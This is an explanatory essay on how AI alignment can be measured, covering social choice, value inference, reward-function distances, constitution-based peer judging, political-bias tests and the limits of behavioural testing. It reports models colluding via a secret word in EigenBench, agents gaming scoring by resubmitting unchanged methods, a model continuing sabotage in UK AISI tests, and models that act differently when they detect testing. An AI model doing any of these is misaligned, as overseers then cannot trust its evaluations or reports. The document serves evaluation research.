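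Contested cases can have a factual answer key if the question is whether people disagreed about them, which is a matter of record. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 examples on which forum users had disagreed, and tested whether models were less certain about these than about clear-cut ones. The models of the time did poorly, scoring between 56% and 69% on a measure where random guessing would score 50%.

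LaCroix and Luccioni similarly recommend that researchers stop claiming that a model is ethical and instead claim that model M aligns with values V in context C. Under Searle's distinction, what a group of people values is a matter of fact, so the dispute about moral truth affects only the further claim that a model aligned with V is good.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane et al., 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) points out that choosing an ethical theory to define a system's values is itself a value-laden decision.

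### How a science of well-being can be objective

Social scientists already work with concepts that depend on values. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls findings such as "long commutes are associated with lower well-being" mixed claims, meaning empirical claims in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. "This model is aligned" is also a mixed claim. In well-being research, some psychologists define well-being as a balance of positive over negative emotions, some as satisfaction with life, and some as good functioning, and the choice of definition can change the result. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being.

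The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought scientists could keep such value judgements out of their work by making only conditional claims, such as "if well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes reduce it". LaCroix and Luccioni's formula does much the same for alignment. Alexandrova objects that scientists can't study every possible definition, so somebody still has to choose which ones to study. Value judgements also recur throughout the research. For instance, a tester who adopts "avoid harm" as V still has to decide whether a frank answer about drug doses is harmful, and whether refusing to answer is.

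Alexandrova also rejects leaving these decisions entirely to philosophers or the public, because researchers learn about values from facts. Psychologists who knew how institutions affected orphans, for example, had good reason to treat attachment as crucial to a child's well-being.

Alexandrova proposes three rules for handling values rather than trying to remove them. Researchers should state the value judgements behind their measures and check whether a finding holds under rival judgements. If it doesn't, they should put the choice to a deliberation that includes experts, the people who will use the results and the people affected by them. The closest existing example is a consultation between 2010 and 2012, in which Britain's Office for National Statistics asked the public what a measure of national well-being should include. The final measure combined reported happiness with figures such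 as life expectancy.

The second rule can prevent many arguments about AI systems. Suppose model A gives dangerous advice in 2% of test conversations and refuses 10% of harmless requests, while model B's figures are 3% and 15%. A does better whether testers count dangerous advice, needless refusals or both as harm, so they don't have to agree on a definition of harm. If B refused only 4% of harmless requests, the ranking would depend on how bad a needless refusal is compared with dangerous advice, and the people affected should have a say in that.

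These rules make a standard legitimate but don't guarantee that it is correct. A well-run consultation could still endorse a bad standard. *Can the science of well-being be value free?* accepts this, basing the legitimacy of the science on openness and inclusion rather than on getting well-being "right". Alexandrova also acknowledges that such deliberations are expensive and may not work. But a developer who follows the rules at least can't present a contested value judgement as a technical detail.

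### Measuring a gap without a formula

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) accepts that testers may be able to check simple, well-specified tasks, but argues that measuring degrees of misalignment is "impossible in principle" for sufficiently complex goals. The argument would apply even if everyone had the same values. Developers train a system on an objective function, a formula that stands in for what they want. To measure how far the formula is from the real goal, they would have to state that goal formally too. But if they could reliably measure the gap, they could use that measure to design a better formula, and they use an imperfect one because they have no such measure.

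One of LaCroix's own examples suggests that recognising a gap doesn't require a formal goal. Predictive policing software is supposed to reduce crime, but it learns from arrest records, which partly reflect where the police have patrolled. Heavily policed areas produce more arrests, which leads the software to send more police there. LaCroix identifies this fault convincingly without a formula for the right way to reduce crime, needing only the knowledge that a neighbourhood doesn't become more dangerous just because more officers are there to make arrests.

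Partial knowledge of the correct values can be enough to reveal errors in a model's values. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a model to rate how pleasant situations are. It gave 15.2 to winning $100,000, 14.9 to winning $101,000 and 11.5 to winning $101,101. Nobody knows the correct ratings, but a larger prize shouldn't be less pleasant. The model also rated the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than being in a severe car accident.

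Rankings can show the degree of misalignment, which a list of errors doesn't. For the well-being part of ETHICS, workers ranked pairs of scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. A model's score is the percentage of pairs it puts in the same order as the workers did. The best model scored 81.9% on the ordinary test and 67.4% on a harder version, where guessing would give 50%. These scores measure how closely a model agrees with human judgement, without requiring a definition of pleasantness.

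LaCroix could reply that the workers' rankings are just another proxy. That is a serious problem when people judge badly, and Bowkis and colleagues fear that people will do so when assessing evidence that a powerful model is safe. But measurement then requires people who can judge individual cases well, which is a weaker requirement than a formal statement of the goal.

Measuring the gap also doesn't guarantee that it can be closed. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on millions of thumbs-up ratings, and each month asks 300 users whether its advice worked. The survey shows how misleading the ratings are, but 300 answers may be far too few to train on. If the company did train on them, Goodhart's law would apply, and the company would need a new check kept out of training. METR's comparison of test scores with maintainers' verdicts was a check of this kind, and it didn't require a formula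 for a good patch.

LaCroix's argument does show that such measurements will be incomplete. They miss failures that no judge recognises, and a different sample of cases could give a different result. LaCroix would rather ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and treat the answer as a decision about risk under uncertainty. This is a better question for most purposes, but answering it responsibly requires at least a rough estimate of how aligned the system is.

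### Three groups and three behaviours

A single score for alignment with human values requires a single standard, but people's values conflict. Testers could use only the values that everyone shares, but LaCroix argues that there are practically none, apart from abstractions such as justice and fairness that are too vague to guide a system. This seems too pessimistic, since hardly anyone defends stealing from a lost wallet, and testers can check whether a system does. Still, shared values leave many practical questions open, so testers would also have to combine conflicting values.

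Suppose people ask a chatbot how to go without food for ten days. It could answer plainly, answer with warnings or decline. Its users fall into three groups:

| Group | Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants information | 40% | Answer plainly | Warn | Decline |
| Wants caution | 35% | Warn | Decline | Answer plainly |
| Dislikes lectures | 25% | Decline | Answer plainly | Warn |

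The people who dislike lectures think a doctor should answer this question, but that if the chatbot does answer, it should not moralize.

Among users, 65% prefer a plain answer to a warning, 75% prefer a warning to a refusal, and 60% prefer a refusal to a plain answer. Whichever behaviour the developer chooses, most users would prefer one of the others. Theorists have studied such cycles since Condorcet in the eighteenth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains one with three voters.

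Other methods do produce a winner, but not the same one. Plain answers win if only first choices count. If each user instead gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, warnings win, with 110 points for every 100 users, against 105 for plain answers and 85 for declining. If the developer then rules out declining, plain answers beat warnings by 65 to 35, although no user has changed their mind about either.

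In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking while meeting three conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place it higher; the collective order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two; and no single person's preferences may always prevail. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle, and the points system fails because the order of warnings and plain answers can depend on whether declining is an option.

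Arrow's theorem does not imply that every real disagreement leads to a cycle. If the people who dislike lectures had ranked warnings second and plain answers last, warnings would have beaten plain answers by 60% to 40% and declining by 75% to 25%. Every group's preferences would then fit a scale from most open to most restrictive, with options ranked lower the further they are from the group's favourite. Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces no cycles when preferences fit a scale in this way. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the rankings in the classic cycle don't fit any such scale.

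Arrow's methods also use only rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen argued that judging what is best for a society may require more information, such as comparisons between people's gains and losses. If plain answers slightly pleased 40% of users but put a few others in hospital, the rankings in the table would not show that difference in severity.

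The theorem also doesn't prevent testers from measuring alignment with each group separately. If a chatbot answers plainly 60% of the time, warns 30% of the time and declines 10% of the time, those are also the rates at which each group gets its first choice. The average, weighted by group size, is 37%, which isn't close to the rate for any group except perhaps the people who want caution. Separate scores also fit LaCroix's view that a system can be well aligned with some people and badly aligned with others.

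Someone still has to decide which groups' scores to report. LaCroix warns that people who are affected by a system but don't build, sell or use it are easily left out. Demographic groups may also be a poor choice, since much of the disagreement among raters is between individuals rather than groups. And a developer who has separate scores still has to decide what to build. A chatbot could let each user choose a setting, but a self-driving car can't favour both its passengers and the pedestrians in front of it.

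Some philosophers suggest that people with different values could agree on a fair procedure for choosing the standard. Testers could then measure how well a system conforms to that standard. LaCroix thinks this would reduce conflict over who decides, but doubts that any real procedure could be completely fair, because some people have more power, expertise and information than others.

### Inferring values from behaviour

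To measure alignment with a group's values, researchers have to find out what those values are. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's values, even to an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

They describe a person with two functions. The reward function *R* gives the value that the person places on each action in each situation. The planner *p* turns those values into behaviour, π, and includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The observer knows π and has to find a pair for which *p*(*R*) = π. Suppose Sam watches videos until two every morning instead of going to bed. At least three explanations fit:

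| What Sam values | How Sam chooses |
|---|---|
| Videos more than sleep | Does what Sam values most |
| Sleep more than videos | Does what Sam values least |
| Neither | Watches videos regardless of values |

Watching Sam for another year wouldn't help, because all three explanations predict the same behaviour every night. In fact, any values are compatible with any behaviour, since the planner could ignore values and always produce that behaviour.

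The last two explanations look contrived, so it is tempting to apply Occam's razor and choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. For any planner *p*, they define −*p* as the planner that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its opposite. It follows that:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

Reversing both the values and the planner therefore leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program hardly any longer. An explanation that attributes no values to the person is simpler still, because it only has to describe the behaviour. A realistic explanation would also have to specify the person's biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate or wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue but don't prove that this makes realistic explanations more complicated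 than those with no values.

Yet people judge each other's values and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, and hope that researchers can identify a minimal set of them. For example, researchers might assume that people generally pursue what they value but give too much weight to immediate pleasure. Under that assumption, if Sam buys an app that blocks videos after midnight, the purchase is good evidence that Sam would rather sleep. The proof therefore still allows values to be measured, but any measurement depends on an assumption about how people err.

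These assumptions vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and other work in which people disagreed about which choices were rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Researchers should therefore state their assumptions and check whether their conclusions hold under others, as Alexandrova recommends for definitions of well-being. The same applies to research on language models. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to models' choices by assuming that a model picks the outcome it values more, apart from random error.

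Looking at how someone reaches a decision could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and stays in the game against Bob. She might want his money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she might want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he seems confident. Her action is the same in both cases, but her calculations are different. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to find out which calculation she used, provided the names in the code were accurate. With a human brain, researchers would first have to work out what its parts represent.

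Researchers can also ask people what they value. The answers are also behaviour that has to be interpreted, and some people may be too embarrassed to answer honestly. But assuming that people mean what they say after careful thought is usually safer than guessing their values from habits such as staying up late. If a company or a legislature adopts a written rule as the standard, testers still have to interpret the rule, but they don't have to infer anyone's values from their conduct.

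## Measuring alignment to a stated standard

Suppose a company requires its chatbot to respect users' autonomy and hires a tester to measure how well it complies. The tester must first decide what counts as respect. If a user says they plan to stop taking a prescribed drug, a chatbot that objects twice could be judged either disrespectful or reasonably concerned.

### From a rule to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework that social scientists use to measure contested concepts such as democracy and ideology. It has four levels, shown here with invented details for the autonomy rule:

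| Level | "Respects the user's autonomy" |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the phrase, such as informed choice, freedom from pressure and having one's decisions accepted |
| Systematized concept (an explicit definition) | How often the chatbot acts without approval, withholds an option the user asked about, or repeats an objection after the user has decided |
| Measurement instruments | Written guidelines with examples, two trained annotators and a rule for combining their counts |
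| Measurements | 14 violations in 200 conversations, or 0.07 per conversation |

Keeping the levels apart also separates disputes about the definition from disputes about the instrument. A doctor might argue that repeating an objection is not a violation when the user's decision is dangerous. People can join that dispute about the definition without understanding the software. A statistician might find a fault in the instrument, such as annotators overlooking half of the withheld options.

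Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often build an instrument to measure a broad concept without first defining it precisely. For example, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks of stereotyping, defined a stereotype only in general terms, so crowd workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

Nobody has a list of correct autonomy scores, so the tester needs indirect evidence of validity. If the counts are valid, they should roughly match those from another sound measure of autonomy and help predict related events, such as complaints about being lectured. They should also differ from measures of other properties. A chatbot that silently obeyed every order would have no violations under the definition in the table, so the tester should check that the score isn't just measuring obedience. Wallach and colleagues also count the consequences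 of measuring as part of validity. If the company trained the chatbot to reduce its violations, the chatbot might stop warning people about dangerous drug combinations.

Writing the explicit definition is itself difficult. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 draft definitions of hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy by two methods, and converted a published definition of each concept into the same format. One expert per concept spent about 15 hours grading the three versions from 1 to 5. All three definitions of hate-based rhetoric got 1 for clarity. For empathy, the published definition got 2 and the better of o3's drafts got 4. Two experts are too few to show whether AI drafts are better, and the published definitions may have lost clarity in the conversion. Even so, a published standard can be too vague to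 apply.

### A known reward function

Alignment has an exact definition when someone can write down their values as a reward function. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call a robot's policy π aligned with a person to within ε if, for every starting situation *s*:

V\*(*s*) − V^π(*s*) ≤ ε

Here V\* is the expected total reward of the best possible policy, and V^π is that of the robot's policy, both according to the person's reward function. Alignment is exact when ε is zero. The researchers wanted a short set of questions, like a driving test, that would establish alignment without anyone watching the robot in every situation.

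The owner of an office delivery robot might assign −1 to each minute of delay and −50 to each collision with a person. No detour around a person in the building takes more than ten minutes, so the owner wants the robot always to take the detour and otherwise to be quick. To test whether the robot's preferences lead it to do this, it is enough to check that it prefers arriving sooner when nothing else changes and prefers a ten-minute delay to a collision. A robot that assigned −1 to each minute and −20 to a collision would pass both checks and behave as the owner wants in this building. In a building with 30-minute detours, however, it would run into people when the owner wanted it to go around.

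Brown and colleagues prove that such tests can work under two main assumptions. The robot must be rational, meaning that it always chooses the option that scores highest under its own reward function. That function must also be a weighted sum of features the tester knows, such as minutes and collisions. If the robot's reward also depended on staying near its charger, the two answers would no longer guarantee good behaviour. A tester who can only observe actions can't prove exact alignment, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same situation.

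In a driving simulation with a known reward function, the best tests classified every case correctly, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot study that used real people's preferences, the test was right 72% of the time.

Developers may also want to measure how far a system's learned reward function is from the intended one. Subtracting one set of numbers from the other is a poor way to do this. If the delivery robot's owner doubled both penalties, the numbers would change a great deal, but the best behaviour would stay the same. Penalties of 0.01 and 0.5 are numerically close to rewards of 0.01 and 0.5, but they would produce opposite behaviour.

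*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by standardising both functions before comparing them. The method first removes differences that can't affect which policy is better, such as a bonus that the robot gets on entering a room and loses on leaving. It then removes differences of scale and calculates the distance *d*, which is zero only if the two functions rank all possible policies in the same order.

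The distance also limits how much harm the wrong reward function can do. Let J₁ be a policy's value under the intended function R₁. If the learned function R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then for some constant *U*:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ *U* × (max J₁ − min J₁) × *d*(R₁, R₂)

If the best and worst policies differ by 200 points and *U* × *d* is 0.05, switching to a policy that the learned function prefers can lose at most ten points. In small simulated environments, one version of the distance correlated at 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for two earlier measures. Estimates were less exact for a simulated robot arm. Two functions whose true distance was zero had an estimated distance of 0.90, and two opposite functions had one of 1.71, so the estimates were useful mainly for ranking.

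To calculate the distance, a developer needs both reward functions and a way to sample how the environment responds to actions. LaCroix says developers lack the intended function for complex human goals. The distance is still useful in experiments where researchers invent the "true" function and check whether a learning method recovers it. They can also use it to compare two learned functions, but both could be wrong even if they agree closely.

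### A written constitution

Companies usually describe the character they want a model to have in words. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, rank models by how well they fit such a description, which they call a constitution. Their constitution for universal kindness has eight criteria. One favours the reply that seems "motivated by actual caring rather than performative concern". There is no answer key, because reasonable judges can disagree about which reply that is. Instead, the models judge one another:

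1. Two models reply to the same prompt, usually a question from a Reddit forum. They haven't seen the constitution and don't know that anyone will judge them.
2. A third model, which doesn't know who wrote the replies, comments on each one in the light of the constitution. It then picks the better reply on each criterion or declares a tie. It does this with the replies in both orders, and contradictory choices count as a tie.
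3. Software fits a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that allows for ties and lets each judge interpret the constitution differently.
4. The results become a trust matrix. Each row belongs to one judge and gives the estimated share of cases in which it would pick each model's reply as the best.
5. Each model's score is the average trust that the judges place in it, weighted by the judges' own scores.

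The last step looks circular, but it has a definite solution. Take three models with this trust matrix:

| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If all three judges count equally, the scores are the column averages: 0.233, 0.500 and 0.267. Using these scores as the judges' weights gives A a new score of 0.233 × 0.2 + 0.500 × 0.3 + 0.267 × 0.2 = 0.250. B gets 0.477 and C gets 0.273. After a few more rounds, the scores settle at about 0.248, 0.479 and 0.273, which form the stationary vector of the matrix. A's final score is slightly higher than its simple average because B, the judge with the most weight, gives A a larger share of trust than the other judges do. On the points scale that Chang and colleagues use, where 1500 means an equal share of trust, the models get 1449, 1563 and 1465.

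The weighting assumes that models that fit the constitution better are also better at judging whether others fit it. Chang and colleagues think this is probably true for kindness but perhaps not for plain speaking. The scores are also relative. They always add up to 1, so they can show which model is kindest but not whether any is kind enough.

The researchers had seven people, including some of the authors, judge about 50 prompts each for kindness. For each person and each model, they calculated a distribution of trust across eight models. They then compared pairs of judges by adding up the absolute differences between their distributions, which gives a number from 0 (identical) to 2. They report an average of 0.3133 between people and 0.3130 between people and models, and conclude that models approximate people about as well as people approximate each other.

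But the first average includes each person's zero distance from themselves. Without those seven pairs, it rises to about 0.366, so people were closer to the models than to one another. This doesn't mean that the models are better judges of kindness, because each person gave only about 400 verdicts, probably far fewer than each model, and chance errors add more to the distance between two people than to the distance between a person and a model. The seven people also disagreed considerably about what the constitution meant.

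The researchers also tried the method on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions for which the correct ranking of the models is known. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without seeing the key. Their scores put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order (a Kendall's tau of about 0.77), which is far better than chance, although the third-best model came eighth. The result is weaker evidence that the method can measure kindness. A model that is good at physics can recognise a correct answer, and wrong answers tend to differ, so agreement among judges suggests that an answer is correct. Judges of kindness could agree because they learned the same manners from similar training data.

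Weighting can't correct a bias that all the judges share. If every row of the matrix were (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), those numbers would also be the final scores. B might score highest because it is the kindest, or because all the judges favour its longer replies. Comparing the models' judgments with those of human judges would reveal the bias only if people didn't share it.

Judges can also favour one another deliberately. Chang and colleagues instructed some models to put a secret word in their replies and to prefer replies that contained it. As more of these colluders were added, their scores rose quickly, but the three honest models' scores changed little relative to each other. The colluders didn't always follow the instruction, and the researchers expect that with a more forceful instruction they would have dominated once they were in the majority.

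Scores depended more on the choice of prompts than on the wording of the constitution. When five models each wrote a constitution for conservatism from the same ten principles, the standard deviation of each model's score across the five versions was at most 16 points. On kindness, however, Claude 4 Sonnet was 62 points ahead of Grok 4 on questions from Reddit and 99 points behind it on requests that volunteers had written for an AI assistant. In another experiment, five models each played five personas, such as a Taoist or a corporate assistant. Differences between personas of the same model accounted for 79% of the variation in scores, and differences between models accounted for the other 21%. A kindness score therefore describes a model with a particular system prompt, tested on particular requests.

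### What users perceive

A company could also let its users set the standard. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for people who have just used or watched an AI system. The researchers collected 1,429 statements from earlier questionnaires and reduced them to 106 with the help of seven experts. They had 607 people rate the statements after seeing one of six scenarios, including a self-driving car, a household robot and a chatbot that planned trips.

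The final Perceived Value Alignment Scale has 13 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eight concern "value understanding", such as whether the system knows why the user prefers a certain action. Five concern "value manifestation", such as whether it led the user away from what they wanted. The overall score is the average of the two parts' scores, so a system that scores 4 for understanding and 2 for manifestation gets 3.

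The two-part structure held in a second sample of 259 people. Answers within each part were consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89 for understanding and 0.91 for manifestation, where 1 is the maximum. Scores also differed between good and bad behaviour in a test with 658 people. Some saw a car wait for a safe gap in traffic, and others saw it make a risky turn. Some saw a travel agent plan a budget trip to London, and others saw it plan an expensive one to London, Ontario. The better system's manifestation score was higher by 0.81 standard deviations for the car and 0.96 for the travel agent. The differences in understanding were smaller, at 0.24 and 0.45.

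The division into two parts may be partly due to the wording. All five manifestation statements are negative and all eight understanding statements are positive, and questionnaires often produce separate groups of positive and negative items for that reason alone. One understanding statement is that the system and the user have "similar identities", but a system could understand somebody very well without being similar to them, just as a good nurse may have little in common with a patient.

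The scoring is subjective, and users can't account for what they don't know about. An assistant that secretly sold their data would keep its high score until they found out. The scale also leaves out everyone else the system affects, such as a cyclist beside a self-driving car that drives aggressively.

Hegemann and colleagues suggest that developers might one day use the scale in training, but they warn that a system "may learn to appear understanding rather than to understand". They recommend pairing the scale with behavioural measures that don't depend on users' impressions. The participants were all English speakers from the United States and Britain, and they watched or read about the systems instead of using them. The scale also has no norms yet, so a score of 3.8 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the score of another system or an earlier version.

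### Political neutrality

In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office issued guidance on applying the order that December. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models must not favour, so its definition of neutrality depends on a position that Americans disagree about. To comply, a vendor also needs a way to tell whether a model is neutral, and AI companies have measured neutrality in different ways.

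OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT should have no political bias "in any direction" and be objective by default. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*, OpenAI's test had about 500 prompts on roughly 100 topics, each framed from five ideological perspectives. A model graded the replies for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering the sides unequally, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of GPT-4o and o3. MediaPost reports that the remaining bias was mostly personal opinions, one-sided coverage or emotional escalation, and that refusals and dismissals were rare.

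Many of the choices behind these scores were value judgements. *OpenAI reports 30% reduction in political bias with GPT-5* explains that the test's reference answers followed the Model Spec, the company's own document on how its models should behave. OpenAI therefore defined neutrality before measuring it. It also chose the mix of topics, giving 16.8% of the test to culture and identity and 12.9% to the economy and work, and the five ideological perspectives, which determine where the middle lies. Treating a model's stated opinion as bias is a choice too, since some users might prefer a model that admits its leanings to one that hides them.

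The rule about unequal coverage requires the most judgement, because it applies only where several perspectives are warranted. Most people would want a model to present more than one view of abortion but only one of whether the earth is flat. People disagree about whether other questions, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, warrant several views. Even a grader who follows the rule perfectly has to take a side in that disagreement.

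Anthropic tests for political symmetry by pairing requests from opposite political sides and having Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade whether the two replies are even-handed. For its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair as even-handed when one reply was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

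In Wallach and colleagues' terms, this is a dispute about the definition that appeared as a difference between instruments. Suppose a model writes a persuasive essay for a wealth tax, but answers a request for the opposite essay by saying that people hold many views on taxation. This pair of replies fails if even-handedness means equal help, but might pass if it means a neutral tone, since neither reply insults anyone. Some of the disagreement may also be technical, because Claude's grades came from token probabilities and GPT-5's from written verdicts, so Anthropic could not match their thresholds exactly.

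Symmetry can also conflict with other standards. A model that wrote equally strong essays for and against the tax would do well on Anthropic's test but badly on *VAL-Bench*, which rewards a model for taking the same position however the user frames the question.

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors used public perception as the standard. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as leaning left, and that a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral and more trusted. This method measures what people think of the answers, so it can't distinguish a slanted answer from an accurate one that many people dislike.

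Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* notes that the industry has no agreed definition of political bias. A test for political bias can still measure facts, such as how often a model helps one side and not the other, but the result is evidence of neutrality only under that test's definition.

### Ten narrower failures

People disagree less about some other model failures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) defines ten of these narrowly. Sycophancy, for instance, is giving in to a user's stated belief over the truth, and hallucination is making claims that a supplied source doesn't support. The other eight include deception, power seeking and privacy violations.

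The researchers wanted to know whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce these failures. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small open model. They proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time, and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks. Some benchmarks used fixed rules and others used model judges, so the scoring was partly subjective. The result on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the model had achieved:

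(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. If a model started at 0.5 on three benchmarks and reached 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, the shares would be 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their ordinary average is 0.33, but their geometric mean is 0, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on two benchmarks and ignoring the third.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers had proposed ideas for. The comparison favours the agents, because each human idea got one attempt, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 scored methods.

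The improvements carried over to other tests, which is the more important result for measurement. For every failure, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They nearly always reduced the failure in Petri, an automated audit in which one model generates new situations to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. This is good evidence that the benchmarks for a given failure measure something in common. But when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

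Chen and colleagues deliberately chose hidden benchmarks that tested the same mechanism in new circumstances. A model might lie because it is under pressure or because someone instructed it to, and a method that stops one kind of lying may not stop the other. The improvement on deception therefore applies to only one kind.

However, scores on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions, fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed the researchers' check for lost abilities, which could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Whether less deception is worth a ten-point drop in following instructions is a value judgement, but in this experiment the width of a confidence interval determined which drops were acceptable.

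Chen and colleagues found that agents tried to exploit the scoring in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The audit was both the training target and the measure of success, so Goodhart's law is a greater concern here than in the experiments with small models.

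Chen and colleagues describe all of these tests as proxies for how a model behaves in use, and they acknowledge that agents can't work on a failure that nobody has a test for. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if researchers' evidence contains an unnoticed error, they may release a misaligned model believing that it is safe, whereas researchers who find no way to align a model at least know that they have failed. Good scores on tests for ten known failures could encourage researchers to believe that a model is also free of an eleventh that they haven't tested for.

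## What behaviour in tests can show about alignment

Testers have to predict from a few thousand test conversations how a model will behave in millions of real ones, even if their company has settled which standard the model should meet and they mark every reply correctly.

### A clean record

Suppose a model gets through 1,000 test conversations without giving dangerous advice. If its true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean record is:

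(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

If a system fails about 0.3% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 trials is 5%. At any higher failure rate, testers would see at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 1,000 trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate. For any large number of trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

The true rate could be zero, but the clean record doesn't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, at which a model would give dangerous advice 30,000 times in ten million conversations. Lowering the bound to one failure in ten million would take about 30 million clean trials. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks companies must make AI systems millions of times safer to match the risks that people accept from nuclear reactors. If a system now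 fails once in 100 uses, a millionfold improvement would mean one failure in 100 million uses, which would take about 300 million clean trials to confirm by testing alone.

In practice the bound is usually weaker. The 1,000 conversations might consist of 50 scenarios with 20 wordings each. A model that handles one wording well will probably handle the others, and if it always does, the testers have only 50 independent trials and a bound of 5.8%. If the judge overlooks half of all failures, the bound doubles. And if a developer retrains a model until it passes the same 1,000 conversations, passing them becomes a less reliable sign of how the model behaves elsewhere, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

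The bound also applies only to conversations like the ones tested. If 1% of real conversations are of a kind that the testers left out, the clean record provides no evidence about 100,000 of the ten million. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether models sabotage safety research, a clean result in one kind of test didn't extend to another. Neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage spontaneously, but Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as the earlier Opus 4.6.

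UK AISI cautions that its clean result comes from a limited number of scenarios, and that the models may have behaved differently because they recognised a test. More testing could remedy the first problem.

### Policies that tests cannot tell apart

Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's belief, correct or not, that someone is testing it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines it more broadly and proves a limit on what tests can establish about models that have it.

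In Santos-Grueiro's framework, an evaluation regime is a test procedure, such as a benchmark, and the finite set of interactions it lets the tester observe. A model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal that carries information about whether it is being tested. The signal could be the tidy format of test prompts, which a model can react to without having any concept of a test. Similarly, a model whose survey answers change with the order of the options might behave differently outside tests without any intent to deceive.

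A hypothesis about a model's alignment specifies what the model would do in every possible interaction. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under a regime if they give every possible test result the same probability. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. The tester observes behaviour in only a finite part of all possible interactions.
2. The hypotheses include some in which behaviour depends on signs of testing.
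3. At least two hypotheses predict the same behaviour in the tests and different behaviour elsewhere.

No behavioural test within the regime can therefore show which of those two hypotheses is true. The probability of a test record depends on what the tester does and on the probability of each of the model's actions. Both hypotheses give every action in the tests the same probability, so they also give every record the same probability, and repeating the tests doesn't help.

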